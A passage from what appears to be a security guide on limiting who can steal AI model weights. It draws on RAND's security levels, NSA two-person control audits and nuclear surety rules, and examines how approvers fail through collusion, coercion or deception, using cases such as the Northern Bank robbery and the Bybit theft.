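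An alarm that sounds whenever someone uses the account doesn't reduce the count, because a thief needs to use the account only once. Limiting what the account can do is better. If it can restart servers but can't read or export weights, or change who can, having it doesn't make anyone a sole holder. At level 5, RAND goes further and calls for staff never to breach security policies, even when the system is down.

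### Copies that the rule doesn't cover

A developer usually has more than one copy of a model. These may include backups, snapshots that engineers saved during training, compressed versions, and copies on the machines that serve customers. RAND warns that even if security is otherwise comprehensive, an attacker can steal a less secure copy.

Suppose reading the weights from the main store takes two of twenty engineers, but three storage administrators can each read a nightly backup. The backup adds three people who can get the weights alone. If the developer encrypts the backup and puts its key behind the same two-person rule, none of the three can do this.

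At RAND's level 2, researchers may have made copies that nobody has tracked, so developers should either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search the network for them. By level 3, the weights should be in a few centrally managed locations, and staff shouldn't be able to simply make another copy. At any level, a reviewer should ask how the developer searches. A search for exact duplicates would miss a compressed version or a snapshot from the last week of training, which may be almost as good as the finished model. Searching for any very large file and checking for very large transfers catches more of these.

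### Letting someone try

Records show only the routes that somebody thought to record. At level 3, RAND wants a capable outside team to attack the system, with access to its design, code and employee credentials, to test what an insider could do. A narrower test is useful for a count. The developer gives the team one joint holder's access and asks them to reach a dummy file protected in the same way as the weights.

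If they succeed without a colleague's help, everyone with the same access is a sole holder. If they fail, a count of zero sole holders becomes more believable, though how much more depends on how long they had and what they were allowed to try. RAND's level 4 adds a search in which a team starts at the server that stores the weights and looks for ways to get data out.

### The NSA's two-person rule

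People can also act alone when a two-person rule does not yet cover them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced such a rule in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor, disclosed its secret surveillance programmes. That month, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, testified that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators (The Washington Times, 2013).

Public descriptions of the rule varied. A press report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) described it as a second check on each administrator's attempts to reach sensitive information. By July, the rule required two administrators to work simultaneously, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013). Another press report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, added that the agency now locked its server rooms and let only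 teams of two enter. Alexander said the rule would take time to spread across the agency, which had some 15,000 sites to fix.

These versions would produce different counts, because the people who check requests may not be the people allowed into the rooms. A rule about rooms also doesn't stop an administrator who can reach the same files from her desk.

The most detailed public evidence comes from *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. The NSA began 40 security measures after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The auditors visited four sites and examined seven of the measures, including two-person control of data centres and machine rooms.

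The auditors concluded that the NSA had only partially implemented that control. The sites followed consistent processes for deciding who could enter, but at three of the four, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys, and the auditors judged its oversight of people and equipment inside the rooms insufficient. Anyone in a room with unlocked racks could touch the machines without a rack key, so a count based on who had rack keys would have been too low. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General did not choose the sites at random, so the results can't be generalized to the whole agency. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) described the published version as heavily redacted.

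Alexander had also planned to cut the number of system administrators by 90 percent, according to Schneier on Security's *Protecting Against Leakers*, which pointed out that two-person control can double personnel costs. The auditors found that the NSA had identified its system administrators and withdrawn privileged access from those who didn't need it, but had not reduced the overall number of people with privileged access. The commentator Marcy Wheeler, quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, noted that the agency lacked solid documentation of how many people had that access. Without a reliable starting number, nobody could have confirmed a 90 percent cut.

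In July 2018, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person control of data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). NSA management agreed with all of the inspector general's recommendations (NSA, 2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism six years after Alexander's announcement.

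These reviews checked whether the controls were in place, and none measured whether the rule had prevented a theft. The NSA's experience is still a reason to ask an AI developer when its two-person rule took effect at each weight store. Until that date, anyone who can open the store alone is a sole holder.

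## Test whether the second person is a real check

Suppose a developer has removed every way for one person to get the weights alone. Its weight store now releases a copy only when one of twelve engineers asks for it and one of eight approvers agrees. If one approver agrees to everything without reading it, any engineer who can send him requests can take the weights whenever she likes. In practice she is a sole holder, though the developer would list her as a joint holder.

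A reviewer therefore has to judge the approvers as well as the software. The most developed standard for this is in the US rules for handling nuclear weapons, which define who qualifies as a second person, how close that person must be and what they must be able to notice.

### Five conditions for a nuclear team

Nuclear texts call the two-person rule the two-person concept. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives its aim as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. ("Surety" is the official word for safety, security and control together.) Two people in the room satisfy the rule only if each meets five conditions, which the 1993 document of the same title also listed.

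The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced the 2013 instruction. It is broader and includes a section on two-person requirements. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), which covers the contractors who assemble and take apart the weapons, sets five similar conditions.

| Air Force, 2013 | Department of Energy, 2026 | Closest match for weight access |
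|---|---|---|
| Holds certification under the Personnel Reliability Program | Holds certification in the Human Reliability Program | The developer has vetted this person and repeats the check |
| Knows the surety requirements of the task | Has technical knowledge of the task, and knows the safety and security requirements | Knows what an export command does and when policy allows one |
| Can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure | Is in a position to detect such an act and take appropriate action | Sees the real command and can block it |
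| Has completed surety training | Covered by separate annual training | Has practised spotting a disguised theft |
| Is designated for the task | Has authorised access to the area | Is a named approver for this weight store |

The third condition disqualifies many people who would pass the others. In the earlier example of a guarded machine room, most of the 75 pairs were one of six engineers with a guard or technician. A guard who can't follow what an engineer is typing could not serve on a nuclear team. Unless the guards can at least stop someone from plugging in a disk, each engineer can bring a guard along and do as she likes. The count then falls from 75 pairs to six people who can each reach the weights alone.

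The first condition is the most expensive. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes how the military and the Department of Energy screen people before they work with nuclear weapons. They investigate each candidate's background, grant a security clearance, assess medical fitness, read the personnel file, confirm professional qualifications and hold an interview. In the interview, candidates can disclose anything that might affect the decision. Officials then re-evaluate each person periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

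Under the 2020 instruction, as reissued with a supplement for Europe and Africa by the U.S. Air Force (2023), people must also immediately report unreliable colleagues and disclose medical or other problems of their own that could affect their work. A developer could copy that duty to report much more easily than a government background investigation.

### Opportunity is enough for a violation

U.S. Air Force units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Under the Air Force instruction, a unit must report a violation whenever a lone individual in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. But one member of a larger team may go into a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's sight, if the weapon can't be reached from there and the others know where he is.

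A count of weight access rests on the same principle, so a reviewer can read access logs more strictly. If an engineer stayed logged in to an unlocked weight store for forty minutes after her colleague left, that would be a violation under the Air Force's definition even if the log shows no copying.

The instruction also restricts who may form a team with whom, and three of its restrictions have close equivalents in weight access.

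- Staff who control entry to a no-lone zone can't form a team with the people inside it. An approver who grants a four-hour session and then goes back to other work is in the position of an entry controller. He has checked who went in, but he isn't a second person for anything that happens afterwards.
- Two people with only interim certification can't form a team. If five of twenty engineers are still in their first months and the store refuses to let two of them act together, ten of the 190 possible pairs disappear, leaving 180.
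- A person who doesn't qualify may enter to do a specific task only with a full two-person team as escort, and the escorts should be able to recognise a wrong act. A contractor who repairs the weight store would therefore need two competent escorts, which makes three people in the room.

Headcount also matters in nuclear work. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires two authorised people for any operation with a weapon. It separately requires units to keep the total number of people to the minimum the operation needs, though it sets no figure. A unit that meets the first requirement must still meet the second.

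### How close the second person must be

The Department of Energy requires closer watching when a weapon is more exposed. No team has to be in the area when a dual-lock system or another approved security system protects the weapon. Otherwise a team must be there, and each member must be able to detect a wrong act and respond. The department's order calls the basic form of this presence "zone coverage."

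Configurations that are easier to damage or misuse, such as a weapon with its conventional explosive exposed, need person-to-person coverage. No one may come within about six feet of the weapon alone. While work is under way, both team members must stay close, watch every operation, and make sure that it is authorised and done correctly. Each is responsible for the safety of the work.

Someone also reads each step aloud, the workers carry it out, and they record that it is complete before the next step begins. One of the two may read only if both can move away from the weapon during the reading. Otherwise, a third person has to read.

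When work stops, the team may step back as long as it can see anyone approaching. Zone coverage is enough again if a closed container or a cover keeps a lone person from reaching the dangerous part immediately.

A developer could vary its own supervision in the same way. Encrypted weights need no watcher if it takes two people to use the key, like a weapon behind two locks. Weights loaded on a server that blocks exports need someone who will see an alarm and can act on it. During an export, a second person should check each command before it runs. Many developers with a two-person rule may use the middle level for everything because it is the easiest to run, which would leave exports no more closely watched than routine work.

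### Emergencies

The U.S. Air Force allows people to depart from the two-person concept when a weapon system's safety rules authorise it, or when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. Even realistic war plan exercises don't count as emergencies.

The Department of Defense manual permits deviations from the safety rules in an emergency, so an emergency may excuse a missing second person. Even then, American units must keep custody of a weapon until a valid order permits its transfer, and nobody may use one without an authenticated order.

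For a developer, that outcome is a copy of the weights leaving its control. An emergency rule rarely needs to let an engineer export the weights without a second person, because copying them elsewhere doesn't usually make an outage easier to fix.

### Keeping people who know the weaknesses out of the team

Since late 2013, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) has barred anyone with "Sigma 14" access from a two-person team that may get access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is a Department of Energy category of sensitive information about how vulnerable nuclear weapons are to a deliberate unauthorised detonation, including scenarios for bypassing the safeguards. The military services must track who has this access and limit their assignments.

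The directive doesn't explain the ban, but the likely reason is that someone who knows how to defeat a weapon's safeguards is more dangerous near the weapon. Each team member is supposed to recognise a wrong act, but a partner who has never seen the bypass scenarios may not recognise the first steps of a bypass. Teaching every team member what to look for would spread the information further. Keeping the few people who have it away from the weapons avoids both problems.

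An AI developer's security team may know of an unfixed flaw in the weight store it tests, and the engineers who write the approval software know that software better than anyone who approves requests. If one of these people also requests or approves copies of the weights, the other member of the pair may not recognise an attack that uses that knowledge.

This conflicts with the advice to keep the list short by letting the same twenty engineers who can open the store approve changes to its software. Under the Sigma 14 approach, separate people would maintain the software, and a team of four would bring the list to 24. The shorter list is probably better for a small developer, which may not have four qualified people to spare. Any developer can still take a person off the roster of requesters and approvers while she knows of an unfixed way to bypass the controls. If the flaw lets her act alone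 even when she is off the roster, she is a sole holder until someone fixes it.

### What the nuclear rules don't promise

The two-person concept guards against people acting alone. None of the five conditions prevents two qualified people from agreeing to misuse a weapon together, and their knowledge of the task would help them do it. Reliability screening reduces this risk by making either of them less likely to agree. This is an inference from how the two measures fit together, since the official descriptions present screening as a way to find trustworthy people and don't mention conspiracy.

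The rules also don't promise complete protection against one person. The Department of Defense directive defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) states that the word "implies an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed". Both departments therefore use several layers of protection and expect any one of them to fail occasionally.

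Sometimes the second person does not act as a check. In 2013 the Air Force disciplined officers from two missile crews for leaving the blast door of an underground launch centre open while one of the two crew members slept. The crews worked 24-hour shifts, and the rules let one officer sleep only if the door was shut. A duty roster would have shown two certified officers on duty, although only one was awake to deal with anyone who came in.

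A physical barrier still stops one person from acting alone when the second person isn't doing their job. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes an account of the Titan II missile, whose two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both. An officer whose partner was asleep still couldn't have launched the missile alone.

A Department of Energy order tells designers to eliminate a hazard if they can, to build in a physical or technical safeguard if they can't, and to rely on procedures only where neither works. The order applies this ranking to accidents, but the reasoning also suits theft. A developer can eliminate part of the hazard by giving researchers tools that never hand over the weights. It can build in a safeguard by designing the weight store so that it can't act without two people. The second person's attention depends on procedure, so it needs the most testing.

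### Three tests for an approver

The nuclear conditions reduce to three questions about anyone who approves access to weights.

| Test | Evidence that supports a yes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can the approver see and understand what the request will do? | The approver can explain past requests from the log: what moved, where to and why | The screen shows only a ticket number or the requester's own description |
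| Can the approver refuse without cost? | Refusals are on record, including some of senior people's requests | The requester sets the approver's pay or deadlines |
| Can the approver stop it once it has begun? | The approver has stopped a practice transfer in time | The copy finishes before anyone could react |

The first test is whether the approver can see what a request will do. An engineer might ask to run a program called "nightly evaluation" that also copies the weights to another machine. An approver who sees only the name won't know about the copying. The approver needs to see the exact commands, the destination and the amount of data, and the system must run exactly what the approver saw. Otherwise the engineer can get approval for a harmless program and replace it before it runs.

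The Department of Energy requires a second, independent safeguard against each credible accident, in case the first one fails. An approver who relies on the requester's explanation doesn't provide that independence, because she could get the request approved by lying to him. He should be able to check the request against something she didn't write, such as the schedule for opening a new data centre.

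On the second test, the incentives in the military and in a company are opposite. An Air Force team member must take immediate steps to stop an unauthorised act, and breaks military law by failing to do so. At a company, an approver is usually worse off for refusing. A refusal may delay a product launch, annoy a colleague and lead to a conversation with a manager, whereas an unnecessary approval almost never has consequences for the approver.

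A reviewer can count an approver's refusals, but the count is hard to interpret, because an approver who has agreed to all of his last 4,000 requests may have received only legitimate ones. The developer can learn more by sending him requests that he ought to refuse, without telling him which they are. Catching ten out of ten is some evidence that he checks carefully, but an approver who misses one bad request in four would still catch all ten about 6 percent of the time. Catching thirty out of thirty is much stronger evidence, since even an approver who misses only one in ten would do that only about 4 percent of the time. These figures assume that the test requests are as well disguised as a real thief's would be.

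Some test requests should come in the name of someone senior, with that person's consent, because an approver may be strict with junior engineers but unable to say no to the head of research.

The third test is whether an approver has time to reverse the decision. At one gigabyte per second, a one-terabyte model takes less than 17 minutes to copy. To give the approver an hour, the developer would have to slow the transfer to about 280 megabytes per second, or 28 if a thief needs only a tenth of the data, as RAND advises developers to assume. It may be easier to copy the model at full speed in encrypted form and release the key an hour later if nobody has objected.

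An approver who passes the first two tests but fails the third is still a check, though he gets only one chance to be right. Failing either of the first two is more serious, because the requester can then get the weights without the approver's real cooperation.

### A request that passes and one that fails

Ruth asks to copy a model to a new data centre. The request goes to Karim, who works in security and has a different manager. His screen shows the file, the destination machine and the number of copies, which is one. He compares these with the migration schedule, which Ruth can't edit, and phones the data centre to confirm that it expects the file. He handles three such requests a week and refused one last month because the destination was wrong. The copy arrives encrypted, and the system releases its key an hour later unless Karim or the data centre's own custodian objects. Ruth and Karim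 are joint holders. (The custodian isn't part of the group, because the key is released without any action on her part.)

Stefan leads a research group and asks to rerun a job. The request goes to Wanda, a member of his group whose performance he reviews. She sees the job's name and a link to a ticket he wrote. It is her fortieth request of the day, and she approves it in six seconds. The job writes the weights to a shared folder, from which Stefan can copy them to a machine at home. The log shows that two authorised people took part, so the developer counts two joint holders, but it should count Stefan as a sole holder.

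Wanda might be a good check on someone else. If she examines requests from other groups carefully and has refused some, she and those requesters are joint holders. The tests therefore apply to a pair of people and a kind of request, so an approver can pass with one requester and fail with another.

### What one weak approver does to the count

Twelve requesters and eight approvers make 96 pairs that can reach the weights. But if requesters can choose their approver and one approver agrees to everything, the count becomes twelve people who can each effectively reach the weights alone, however careful the other seven approvers are.

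If one of eight approvers is weak and the system assigns them at random, a thief has a one in eight chance of reaching him on her first attempt. But if she can withdraw a request and submit it again, her chance rises to about 66 percent over eight attempts. The system can prevent this by sending a repeated request back to the same approver, and by telling the other approvers when one of them refuses a request.

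The effect is smaller when the check fails for only one requester. Suppose the head of research is one of the twelve, and three of the approvers report to her and wouldn't refuse her requests. If she can direct her requests to one of them, she is a sole holder. The other eleven requesters still need a real approval, which leaves 88 pairs, and all eight approvers remain joint holders. Removing her right to choose an approver, or barring approvers from handling requests from their own managers, makes her a joint holder again.

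A reviewer can't test every pair and needs to test only those most likely to fail. These are pairs in which the requester outranks the approver, the two work closely together, or the approver handles far more requests than other approvers do. If one of these pairs fails and the requester can choose the approver, the requester counts as a sole holder.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

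A nuclear team member stands within a few feet of his partner and sees his hands, while an approver of weight access usually sits somewhere else and reads a description of an act that software will carry out. Watching a colleague's session live is closer to the nuclear arrangement, but a single command can start thousands of operations faster than anyone can follow. The nuclear practice of reading each step before doing it transfers better than watching. An approver can read a command carefully before it runs, as long as it is short enough to understand and the system prevents changes after approval.

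Volume is another difference. Two technicians who work on a weapon have no other job while they do it. An approver with sixty requests in an eight-hour day gets one every eight minutes, on top of his own work, and sees about 15,000 a year, perhaps all of them harmless. After approving thousands of these, he will find it hard to read the next one as a possible theft. The developer can help by separating out the few requests that could move weights. If only three of the sixty could result in a copy, a trained approver can give each of them twenty minutes and spend only an hour a day on the task.

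The most important difference is that stealing a weapon leaves an empty space, while copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The Air Force also has two-person teams put seals on certain parts, so that a broken seal shows possible tampering. With a copied file, an approver who made a mistake may never learn of it unless the system keeps a record that the thief can't alter.

Secret cipher keys can also be copied without going missing, which makes them a closer precedent for weights than warheads are. From the late 1960s, John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the Soviet Union lists of the keys that the Navy used to set its cipher machines. After he retired, he obtained more from people he had recruited, including Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman. They had access to the lists through their jobs and could photograph them and put them back. The ring lasted until Walker's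 arrest in 1985.

Two-person integrity addresses this kind of theft. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the most sensitive keys, and the container has two locks so that no one can open it alone. The practice is usually described as a response to the Walker ring. It would have made theft much harder for a custodian alone with a camera, because a second person would have been there at the only moment when the theft was visible. It offers less protection if a spy recruits both custodians at the same post, and Walker had shown that he could recruit colleagues.

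A second person can prevent a theft of weights by looking closely when someone asks for a copy or opens a session that allows one. Someone who reviews the log the following week can only discover the theft. A developer that relies on later review should therefore count people as sole holders if their requests go through before anyone has read them.

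## Weigh collusion, coercion and deception

An attentive approver who is allowed to refuse can still help a thief get the weights. He may agree to the theft (collusion), someone may force him to take part (coercion), or someone may trick him into approving it (deception). Each calls for different protection. Screening staff makes collusion less likely but doesn't protect an approver whose family is held hostage. Requiring more signatures makes coercion harder but doesn't help if the same false display fools everyone who signs.

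### How often people steal together

Some of the best figures on joint theft at work come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It analyses 2,402 cases in which people enriched themselves by misusing their employer's money or property. Two or more people took part in 49 percent of them.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | A quarter of cases cost more than |
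|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

A typical fraud by three or more people cost almost six times as much as a typical fraud by one. ACFE suggests that this is partly because people who work together can get around controls more easily. The share of frauds committed by more than one person ranged from 33 to 72 percent across the eight regions in the survey, and was 54 percent in the technology industry.

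Many of the accomplices didn't work for the victim. ACFE lists 48 percent as other employees, 29 percent as vendors and 11 percent as customers. An employee who passes fake invoices with a supplier's help hasn't beaten a two-person rule, because the supplier was never supposed to check the employee. If these percentages are shares of the frauds committed by more than one person, about 24 percent of all the frauds involved a second employee. ACFE doesn't report how many of those employees were supposed to be checking the first.

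### Why 49 percent isn't the chance that a colleague would agree

The 49 percent doesn't measure how likely an approver is to join a theft, because ACFE's survey includes only frauds that someone discovered. Suppose investigators uncover 100 frauds, 49 of them committed by two people together. The thieves might have asked 49 colleagues, all of whom agreed, or 4,900 colleagues, of whom one in a hundred agreed. The figure would be 49 percent either way, because a refusal rarely leads to a fraud that anyone can investigate.

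ACFE's method probably raises the share as well. ACFE asks each examiner to describe only the largest fraud they investigated over 21 months. An examiner who looked into a $50,000 theft by one person and a $300,000 theft by three would report only the second.

A two-person rule would also change the joint share of frauds. If it stopped all 51 solo frauds in the example and none of the joint ones, the number of frauds would fall by about half, but the joint share would rise to 100 percent. A company that sees only joint thefts may therefore have a rule that works.

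Thieves also choose their partners. An engineer who wants an accomplice will ask a friend she knows is in debt rather than a colleague who reports people for leaving their laptops unlocked. A chosen partner must therefore be more likely to agree than an average approver, which is another reason not to let requesters pick their own approvers.

To measure directly how likely employees are to collude, a developer would have to approach them and record refusals as well as acceptances. RAND lists occasional integrity testing of employees among its level 4 measures, and a developer could run such a test with a pretend recruiter. But a pool of twenty people is too small to give a precise answer. If each employee had a one in ten chance of agreeing, all twenty would refuse about 12 percent of the time. A pretend recruiter is also unlikely to be as patient or well informed as a real one, and staff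 who learn that their employer has tried to bribe them may resent it.

### Conspiracies among trusted staff

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, scholars of nuclear security, argue in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that specialists in their field have been wrong to think conspiracies unlikely. They collected cases from banks, armies and intelligence agencies as well as nuclear sites. In a survey of experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, most rated a single insider a highly credible threat. None gave that rating to several insiders working together, and only a few called such a group "somewhat credible."

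In one database, conspiracies made up about 10 percent of insider crimes. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, one of them her long-serving favourite, conspired to kill her in 1984.

The 10 percent and ACFE's 49 percent differ so much because they describe different crimes. Neither is the chance that a particular colleague would agree to collude, but both are high enough that a developer shouldn't assume that chance is zero. Bunn and Sagan conclude that security systems should, wherever possible, offer substantial protection even against a small group of insiders.

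They also warn against trusting people because they have passed screening. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. In many cases at non-nuclear sites, employees gave no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they were hired.

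ACFE's figures are consistent with this. Of the organisations in its survey, 64 percent had run a background check on the fraudster before hiring, and 88 percent of those checks found nothing worrying. This shows that a clean check is weak evidence about what someone will do years later. The checks may still be useful, since anyone they kept out of a job couldn't appear in the survey.

Colleagues may notice more than a background check would reveal, but they don't always report it. Bunn and Sagan describe a study of insiders who sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Supervisors or co-workers had noticed worrying behaviour by 97 percent of these insiders before the attacks, and the organisations had ignored it. ACFE found at least one warning sign in 84 percent of its cases, most often that the person was living beyond their means. That sign would be less useful at an AI company where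 some engineers have become rich from their shares.

Screening can therefore justify a lower estimate of the risk a joint holder poses, but it doesn't justify leaving that person out of the count.

### The Northern Bank robbery

Bunn and Sagan confirm that the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. In December 2004, robbers dressed as policemen came to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage and forced both men to help. The managers worked a normal day while the gang held their relatives, and the cash was taken out of the building after closing. The gang, which allegedly had links to the Provisional Irish Republican Army, got away with about £26 million.

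The bank's rule stopped anyone from opening the vault alone, so the gang had to seize two households instead of one, which a well-organised group could do. Because neither manager had to be disloyal, no amount of screening would have changed what they did. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of major crimes that found such coercion frequently succeeds.

Prosecutors later charged one of the managers, Chris Ward, with taking part willingly and said his family's kidnapping was a sham. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008. It can be hard to tell a victim from an accomplice, so databases that sort crimes into collusion and coercion probably contain some mistakes. A threatened employee may also keep quiet if he expects his employer to suspect him. A developer can help by telling its staff in advance whom to call and by promising not to fire them for asking for help.

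### Recruiters who hide who they are

RAND lists several kinds of extortion, including threats of physical, legal and financial harm to a person or to their friends and family. States have the most leverage because they can imprison people, but RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. Its examples include accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

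A recruiter can also create the leverage he needs to coerce an employee. He persuades her to do something small, such as copying one harmless file, and pays her for it, then tells her it was a serious offence and threatens to report her unless she does more. The case starts as deception and becomes coercion, but investigators may later call it collusion. The best time to stop it is after the first favour, so a developer needs a way for staff to admit a small mistake without being punished.

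RAND adds that a recruiter needn't reveal whom he works for or what he wants. He can pose as a business contact or an academic and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. He can claim to be working for transparency if she thinks her company should be more open, or to have a plan to slow AI down if she thinks it is moving too fast. Lying about his identity also makes the approach safer for him, because an employee who reports it can't name his real employer.

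An outside recruiter can weaken the usual argument for a two-person rule, which is that an engineer who invites a colleague to steal with her risks being reported. The recruiter could approach the engineer and the approver separately, with a different story for each, so neither would have to trust the other or even know that the other was involved. The engineer would ask for a copy, the approver would let it through, and each might believe that they were the only person breaking the rules.

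### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the tokens in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer, and three signers, including its chief executive, approved the transaction that emptied it.

The signers' screens showed a routine transfer to another of Bybit's own wallets, but the instructions they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet that held the money. The signers used a web page from Safe, which supplies software for shared wallets. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page to display the expected transfer while passing different instructions to the signers' devices. Each signer had a separate signing device, but the devices displayed the instructions in a form that was very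 hard to interpret.

All three signers at Bybit were honest and nobody threatened them. The thieves only had to control what the signers saw, and a fourth or fifth signer looking at the same page would probably have signed too. At Ronin, by contrast, the thieves needed to control five of nine signatures.

A list of Bybit's signers would not have included anyone at Safe, yet control of one Safe developer's computer was enough to begin the theft. AI developers may have the same problem with approval software they buy. RAND's level 3 bars third-party services from having access to the weights, but the supplier of an approval page could satisfy that rule and still control what the approvers see. A person who can alter the page alone belongs on the list as a sole holder if the approvers have no other way to check a request. If the attack also requires a real engineer to submit a request, the two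 of them are a sufficient group.

An attacker can deceive approvers by causing a real emergency. RAND describes how an attacker could deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting the organisation to bypass its own defences in the rush to repair it. An approver who gets an urgent request during the outage would see that the outage is real, but might not know that the attacker caused it.

### Why two people fail at the same time

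Suppose each of two approvers misses one disguised request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. If both rely on a page that someone has altered, they may both miss the request every time. A second approver therefore adds less protection when the two are likely to make the same mistakes.

| What both people share | How one cause can defeat both |
|---|---|
| Team | A friendship or a shared grievance makes it easier for one to recruit the other |
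| Manager | One person can put pressure on both, or tell both to hurry |
| Site | One gang can follow both home on the same evening |
| Device | One flaw in a laptop model, or one dishonest administrator, can give a thief both logins |
| Software | One altered page can mislead both |

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Independence matters for people too, although RAND doesn't put it that way. Under a two-person rule, two engineers who share a team, a manager, an office and an approval page provide much less protection than two independent people would.

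Whoever is counting can record these five things for each role in an approval. For example, if the same two administrators manage the laptops of all the requesters and approvers, those administrators belong in the count (for the reasons given in "Find anyone who can act without the second person"), and the developer also knows which shared weakness to remove first.

### Keeping the failures apart

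**Independent views of the request.** The most direct protection against deception is to show each approver the request on a different system. One could read the command on the export server's own display while the other checks it on a device from a different supplier that shows the destination and file size in plain words. Maintaining two systems costs the developer money. The protection also fails if both systems get their information from the same place, so the second device must work from the exact command that will run, not from the first system's description of it.

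**Rotating pairs.** If twenty engineers always work in the same ten pairs, a dishonest pair can act on any day. If the system instead draws new pairs at random every week, any two engineers may end up together, so the number of pairs that could reach the weights rises from 10 to 190 even though theft has become harder. Rotation would make two conspirators wait nineteen weeks on average to work together, but they would still have about a 94 percent chance of being paired at least once in a year.

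Drawing the approver only when a request arrives works better. A requester then can't know who will see her request, and she would have to win over all eight approvers to be certain of getting a willing one. The draw must be unpredictable, because insiders can exploit a pattern. Bunn visited a Russian institute where staff leaving a vault of nuclear material passed through two radiation detectors. Work in the building next door set off the more sensitive detector every Thursday, so the institute switched it off on those days, and every insider knew that a thief would then face only the less sensitive one.

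In ACFE's survey, organisations that rotated jobs or required staff to take holidays had a median fraud loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those that did neither, and their frauds lasted eight months instead of twelve. Other controls at those organisations may explain part of the difference. It probably also overstates the benefit for weights, because a new person taking over the work may discover a long-running fraud, but a thief needs only one afternoon to copy the weights. Rotation also means training more people to judge requests, and those who rotate out may still have to stay on the list.

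A developer can have the requester and approver report to different managers, such as the heads of research and security, so that neither manager can put pressure on both. However, an approver from another department may know less about the work and find a false explanation harder to spot. The separation also ends at the top, because both departments usually report to the same chief executive. RAND includes attacks in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate, and two employees who answer to those leaders offer little protection against such attacks. A developer could require someone who reports to the board to approve any request from the chief executive.

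If the two people are in different cities, a gang has to carry out two kidnappings at once. The Northern Bank managers lived in separate homes, but the gang could still reach both in one evening. Putting the two people in different countries would make this much harder. However, an approver several time zones away may be asleep when a request arrives, and he can't see what the requester is doing. Distance protects less against a state, which can threaten relatives within its borders wherever the employees live. Pairing employees by where their relatives live would be intrusive and might be illegal.

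**Duress signals.** Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch them off but silently calls for help. An approval system could offer a similar code, and if the developer releases the key to a copied file only after a delay, the silent signal could stop the release. But the approver has to be willing to use it. An approver whose children are being held hostage may follow the gang's instructions exactly, particularly if he thinks the gang has an informant who knows about the code. The police and the developer also need a plan for what to do after the signal, because the gang may still have its hostages when it discovers that it won't get the key.

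The people who receive a duress signal also have to take it seriously. In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and set off several detectors. Nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of investigating them. A developer that tests its duress signal should make sure someone responds every time.

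A delay between approval and release gives other people time to notice collusion, coercion or deception. With a day's delay, someone at Bybit could have decoded the transaction on a separate computer. RAND accepts that its level 3 security reviews may introduce a significant delay, and this slows legitimate work, such as moving a model to a new data centre. As with RAND's 24-hour wait for code changes, the delay helps only if someone looks at the request.

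Delay has mixed effects on coercion. The Belfast gang held its hostages overnight and through a working day, so an extra hour would have made little difference. A longer wait would increase the gang's risk of discovery, but it could also prolong the hostages' ordeal. Delay is most useful if potential kidnappers know about it beforehand. They have less reason to take an approver's family if they know that a release takes two days and that people in another country can stop it.

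### More people for each approval

Requiring three people instead of two forces a thief to recruit, threaten or fool one more person. This helps against collusion, because each additional person asked to join may report the others. A thief who uses coercion has to threaten one more household. The third person helps against deception only if they see something that the other two don't.

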